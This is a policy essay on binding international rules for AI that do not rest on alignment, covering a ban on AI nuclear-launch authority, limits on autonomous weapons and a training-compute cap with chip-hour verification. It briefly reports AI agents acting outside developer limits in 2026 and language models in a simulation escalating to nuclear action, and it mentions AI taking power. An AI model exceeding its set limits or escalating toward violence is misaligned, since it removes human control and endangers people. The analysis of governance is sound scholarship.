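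Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seem to work through norms and social pressure rather than slower legal processes. For example, the Pentagon cancelled its laser more than thirteen years before the United States ratified the blinding laser protocol, so a study that dated the treaty's effect from American ratification would have missed the cancellation.

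## What the record implies for AI rules that do not rest on alignment

The five treaties show that governments could justify binding AI rules without assuming that AI will escape human control. Governments restricted nuclear weapons, nerve gas and blinding lasers because of what people might do with them. The misuse, stability, sovereignty and humanitarian rationales could all apply to AI systems that obey their owners perfectly.

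The treaties do not show that AI rules based on these rationales would be strict, verified or lasting. Some of the five required little of their members, one has no verification, and treaties with thorough inspections, such as New START, have ended. How much an AI rule could require depends on what it forbids, how badly governments want what is forbidden, and whether rivals can check compliance.

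In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. Assuming perfect obedience is still useful because it shows which reasons for rules would remain if developers solved that problem.

### Watching chips instead of software

Vaynman and Volpe's two measures suggest that AI software would be very hard to limit. Distinguishability is low because the same model can summarise hospital records or an intelligence agency's intercepts with no visible change. Integration is high because armed forces can use AI for almost anything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and routine office work. This combination puts AI software, along with cyber weapons and drones, in the category with the worst prospects for agreement, which Vaynman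 and Volpe call the dead zone.

Inspectors would also have nothing to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to predict what models will do from their internal workings, but these methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

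The hardware is easier to watch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three useful properties of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and quantifiable, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run. It is also excludable, because few companies can make advanced chips and governments can block sales. On 16 November 2026, for example, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to such chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

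But these properties show how much computing a site can do, not what it is used for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a large, fixed installation, like a silo, but like biotechnology it may serve commercial customers, permitted research and military programmes at once. An inspector who checks its chips and network traffic also learns how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks are.

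*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, more optimistically, that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This might be true of a secret government project on its own site, but it fits the present much less well, because private companies build the most capable models and sell access to them.

A rule can avoid part of the problem by limiting the scale of training instead of its purpose. If every training run above a certain size is illegal, an inspector doesn't need to know whether the model is for medicine or war. The Chemical Weapons Convention couldn't take this approach, because no government would ban large quantities of chlorine. For AI, such a rule would also stop harmless projects.

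### No AI authority over nuclear launch

A treaty that barred any AI system from ordering a nuclear launch would be meant to preserve stability, and that rationale would hold even for a perfectly aligned system. If faulty sensors indicated an attack, an obedient system with launch authority would follow its owner's instructions for responding to one and start a war by mistake. It might also act before anyone could call the other side.

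Most nuclear powers would give up little by signing, because leaders have few reasons to hand over a decision they can make themselves. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation in the 1980s, but by most accounts it still left the final step to officers in a bunker.

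Verification would be nearly impossible. The rule concerns software inside a nuclear power's most secret system, and an inspector who understood that system would know much about how to disable it. But under Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable deal, inspectors might not be necessary. In the earlier example, an attempt to arm cost 1 and had a 10 percent chance of success in each round, and the two states together saved 20 by avoiding a race. If nobody can detect a failed attempt, a state that cheats expects to lose only 0.1 × 20 = 2. The deal holds if success is worth no more than 30 to that state, since 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a deal can survive without monitoring when the forbidden thing is worth little.

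The closest precedent for a rule requiring human control over nuclear launches is the Seabed Treaty. Such a rule would be easy to agree on and would require little of governments, which have already accepted most of it informally. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account that Lonergan quotes. Turning that statement into a binding treaty would change little about what either country does today, but like the seabed ban it might be worth having if one of them later changed its mind.

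The statement also covers only the decision. AI could still interpret radar data, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a response to a president with ten minutes to decide. The American strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces relies on AI to analyse incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the strategy extends to nuclear command and communications. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Simulations with models that are now old are weak evidence about any real military system, but they do suggest that a rule about who gives the final order could miss much of the danger. A rule that also limited AI advice would cover more of it, but armed forces want that advice and nobody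 outside could check whether they were using it.

### Weapons that select human targets

The second candidate rule would limit weapons that find and attack people without a person approving each target. The main reason for it is humanitarian, and part of the case does not depend on alignment. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a lawyer at the ICRC, objects to an algorithm deciding who lives and dies. She says this is "not something that you can fix with better technology", so her objection applies equally to a weapon that never makes mistakes.

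Other arguments for the rule do depend on control. The Red Cross also calls autonomous weapons "unpredictable", unlike a bullet with a known trajectory, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. That objection would weaken if a weapon reliably did what its commander intended. The argument about misuse would get stronger, because a murderer could rely on the weapon too. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons.

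Drones that pick their own targets have high military value because they can carry on when jamming cuts them off from their pilots. One soldier can also control many more drones if they need less supervision. In Ukraine, operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. Manufacturers there still expect a person to make the decision to strike.

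Verification is difficult because the forbidden feature may be a few lines of code. For example, a drone may identify a soldier and wait for its operator to press a button before it attacks. A software update could remove the wait without changing how the drone looks, how it flies or what explosive it carries, so an inspector who examined it before the update would not know whether it still waits. States could agree to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike, but using them to prove compliance would mean giving an enemy details of their operations.

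How much armies would give up under the rule depends on its wording. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Generals don't want weapons they can't predict, so they would lose little under the first ban. Banning every weapon that selects human targets would deny several armies something they are working hard to get.

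### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments tried to start negotiating such a rule in November 2026, at the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW produced the laser protocol and still works by consensus among its 128 parties. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for talks on an instrument, according to A News. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a rulebook.

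Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Delegates reached a compromise before dawn on 21 November. It gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the deal a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and one campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger". Both reactions are understandable. The parties have agreed to draft something for the first time in more than a decade of discussion, but the experts must also work by consensus, so Russia and the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

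Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says that more than 100 governments wanted new law, while Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea, which all develop AI weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement. This fits the pattern in the five treaties, where governments gave up less when a weapon had more military value.

China seems to be an exception, since it develops AI weapons but said it was willing to accept a new protocol. It may have risked little by saying so while Russia and the United States were opposed. In 2018 China also defined the weapons it wanted to ban so narrowly that hardly any real weapon fits the definition, which requires, among other things, that nobody can switch the weapon off once it is launched.

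States disagree about substance as well as legal form. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in September amending a draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that governments can conclude a treaty in as little as 15 months. That is realistic if willing states negotiate outside the convention, as they did over cluster bombs, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out again.

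### The laser protocol as a model

Campaigners have long presented the blinding laser ban as the model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memorandum to the convention's delegates, argues that governments can ban a weapon before they deploy it, that public revulsion can be reason enough, and that a ban need not hold back related technology. It says major military powers supported the ban partly because a concession limited it to weapons aimed at people. A treaty on autonomous weapons could make the same concession and leave armies free to use them against missiles, tanks and drones.

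The ban on blinding lasers is a fair guide to drafting a ban on autonomous weapons, but a poor guide to whether one would work. The Pentagon could not identify a military need for blinding lasers, and armies that gave them up still had dazzlers. No equally good substitute exists for a drone that can work through jamming. The laser ban also came before any army had deployed the weapon widely, while Brazil's delegate in Geneva said that forces were already using autonomous weapons and that rules were late.

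Violations of a ban on autonomous drones would also be harder to notice than mass blindness from laser weapons, because a death caused by an autonomous drone looks just like a death caused by a piloted one.

Mines Action Canada also claims that the protocol halted American and Chinese work on blinding lasers, but the Pentagon cancelled its laser before delegates adopted the protocol. The memorandum advises delegates not to let questions of military usefulness overshadow humanitarian ones. This may be good campaign tactics, but in 2026 the governments that matter most were worried about military usefulness.

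### A cap on training compute

The third candidate, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is far more ambitious. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Some models that anyone can download already exceed the cap. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The European Union's AI law sets a higher threshold, 10^25, and crossing it only brings extra duties.

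The draft also requires anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly half its rated speed in a common training format, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. One hidden group of this size is therefore not much of a threat, but a hundred could reach the 10^24 cap in about two weeks if their owner could link them efficiently over the internet.

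#### Reasons for a cap if AI obeys its owner

Scher and colleagues think a halt could also win support from people who don't fear misalignment. This is plausible for some of the dangers they list and less so for others. Someone worried about terrorists using AI to design a virus might prefer less drastic measures, such as stronger security at AI companies or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A halt lasting decades would also delay new medicines. Scher and colleagues call a halt the only acceptable answer to misalignment, but describe it merely as an effective tool against the other risks.

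The best case for a cap that does not depend on alignment comes from Katzke and Futerman. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race towards superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology arrived in a sudden leap and undermined nuclear deterrence. But then China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, never discovered the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

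They add that whoever commanded a controlled superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. Neither argument depends on AI disobeying anyone. The two are versions of the stability and sovereignty rationales, though the second concerns a state's own citizens as well as other states.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather that nobody raced and races only because it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would race even if it were certain the other would not. The difference matters because verification can solve a trust dilemma by proving that the other side has stopped. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the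 rational choice for each country.

Which dilemma applies depends on how attractive winning alone would be. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why winning alone would be dangerous: an attack by a rival, loss of control over the system, and concentrated power at home. If AI reliably obeys its owner, the risk of losing control disappears and winning becomes more attractive. Some rulers would also welcome concentrated power at home. The case for a cap is therefore weaker for someone who trusts alignment than for Katzke and Futerman, and it rests mainly on the fear of a preventive attack by a rival.

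The prospect of a decisive advantage from AI gives countries a reason to want a cap, but also a reason to cheat on it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating would be enormous, so a deal would need a very high chance of detection. Daley similarly argues that the leading country has little reason to accept even limited monitoring if it expects its lead to last. If advantages from AI turn out to be gradual and temporary, a deal would be easier to keep but less urgent.

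#### Counting chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how inspectors might check a cap. Inspectors would first find the existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Each data centre would then keep a register of what its chips did, which inspectors would check, for example by re-running some of the jobs in a computing centre that both sides trust. The data centre would also have to show that the hours it could not account for were too few to hide a forbidden training run.

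This resembles the accounting for uranium and plutonium under the NPT, and it has the same weakness at large sites. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would need to account for more than 92 percent of them to rule out a violation. The share rises to more than 99.3 percent if the operator could spread the run over a year. It would be higher still for the largest AI companies, which own far more than 10,000 chips.

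Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are short. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside the group and a slow connection to everything outside. The group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. This is one of the better answers to the monitoring trade-off because inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the company's code.

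Methods built into the chips would reveal even less, but they are not ready. Ansari assessed 20 kinds of hardware control and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but engineers designed these to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person.

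A low cap also makes cheating harder to detect. A thousand H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks while drawing not much more than a megawatt. Many ordinary factories use that much, so satellites could not pick out such a site by its power supply. Enforcing the cap would therefore depend on finding almost every chip, including those sold before the treaty.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed cap on computing, because developers learn to get more from the same amount. A limit on plutonium does not weaken this way, since the explosive potential of eight kilograms stays the same. Scher and colleagues propose also banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and verifying compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. None of the five treaties restricts research this broadly, and inspectors cannot count ideas as they would physical objects.

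Daley examines a milder rule, under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a threshold and open it to monitoring. They could still carry out the run, so the rule would be much easier to accept. But he expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict what inspectors see, the remaining doubt lets opponents demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. He recommends that engineers from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions.

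### How the three rules compare

| Candidate rule | Main rationale | Military value of what it forbids | Verification | Closest precedent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | Stability | Low for most nuclear powers | Almost impossible, but little needed | Seabed Treaty | Easy but shallow |
| Limits on weapons that select human targets | Humanitarian, misuse | High | Very hard before use, partial afterwards | Laser protocol in form, balloon declarations in military value | Easy if narrow, deep but hard if broad |
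| Cap on training compute, with inspection | Stability, sovereignty | Possibly very high | Possible at large sites, but intrusive | NPT safeguards for the method, Baruch Plan for the politics | Deep but very hard |

The table shows the same trade-off as the older treaties. Governments could probably agree quickly on the launch rule because it requires so little of them. The compute cap would change the most, but it would need both intrusive inspection and a political will that does not exist, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In November President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

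### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and the idea has been among the best known in AI governance since then. The detailed versions usually treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. One proposal that Ansari describes combines an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement based on the NPT.

The history of the NPT is a reason for some caution, because the treaty requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. An agency that enforced a compute cap would have to inspect the United States and China, because they have the most chips. In that respect it would be closer to the Baruch Plan, which would also have required the leading power and its main rival to give up control of the technology. An agency modelled on the NPT would inspect everyone else and let the leaders keep their advantage.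 This would be easier to agree on, but most other governments would resent it, and it would not stop the race that worries Katzke and Futerman.

An agency also needs a rule to enforce. The IAEA dates from 1957, but its inspectors had no general right to check a country's nuclear material until the NPT and the agreements under it came into force in the 1970s. Creating an AI agency first might still help, since its staff could develop methods and earn trust while governments argued over the rules.

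Speed is another difference. Ansari thinks AI verification should aim, like IAEA safeguards, to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. That works only if there is time to react, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in hours. Daley points out that an agency that discovers a forbidden training run after the model has been copied is too late to prevent the breach.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

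The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not yet discussed limits on it. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to hold what the American side calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China, in its account, called for jointly preventing "misuse and abuse" of AI and said that it "must be kept under human control". Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they are voluntary, limit nothing and include no verification.

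It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session. Officials from both countries discussed AI during trade talks before the summit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), and the American account of the summit refers to the "next exchange". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up the warning channel (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to take it further when they met in Shenzhen the following week (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

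The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement contains this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

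Even on Bessent's account, the Shenzhen agreement covers only "major" military actions, and a single drone that selects a single soldier as its target is hardly one. In the same week, the American delegation in Geneva declined to accept binding rules on such drones. The agreement looks most like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, extended to other large operations. It may still be useful. The non-binding 1963 resolution on orbital weapons became a treaty four years later, but only because neither side had come to want the weapons by then.

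### Objections to the comparison

Many scholars doubt that we can learn much about AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy and collects the criticisms of it. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is useful throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies do most of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly.

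Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, warn against approaches that would fail, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. She is right about warnings, and the Baruch Plan is a good example. One of the works she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would see a similar AI proposal the same way. The third benefit is weaker, because a proposal that seems worth discussing may still have no chance of being adopted.

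The criticisms weaken the case for copying a particular treaty more than the claim that rules that do not rest on alignment are possible. The four rationales also appear in treaties on gas, lasers and the Moon, which have very little in common physically. But the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter a great deal for verification, the area in which proposals for a compute cap borrow most from the NPT.

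The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, offer a different model. They require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak could become an international emergency. An AI version would require governments to report dangerous incidents and share ways of preventing them. Governments would not have to distinguish military from civilian AI or give up a weapon. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing is a small step toward such a system.

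This model suits accidents and criminal misuse, which all governments want to prevent. It is much less useful against an arms race, because a government won't report its own weapons programme. Compliance can be poor even for diseases. China was slow to disclose the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, which led to the current regulations, and the World Health Organization still has no power to punish a country that hides an outbreak.

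Another objection is that the precedents fail because no earlier weapon had agency, whereas an AI agent can make plans. Scher and colleagues similarly distinguish AI as an increasingly capable tool from AI that stops being a passive tool and takes power from humanity. The treaties offer no precedent for the second danger, which limits what they can support but doesn't refute an argument that concerns only AI that obeys.

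AI agency causes trouble even when the AI obeys. Large illegal programmes have needed many people, and some of them talk, as a defector did about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and Thiergart count whistleblowers and interviews among the methods most likely to work for verifying AI agreements. A government whose AI systems did most of the secret work would have far fewer potential defectors, and the better aligned those systems were, the less likely they would be to reveal the work.

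Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government's AI systems would then sometimes disobey the government. This might make a treaty easier to enforce, even one that rests on the assumption that AI does what its owner wants.
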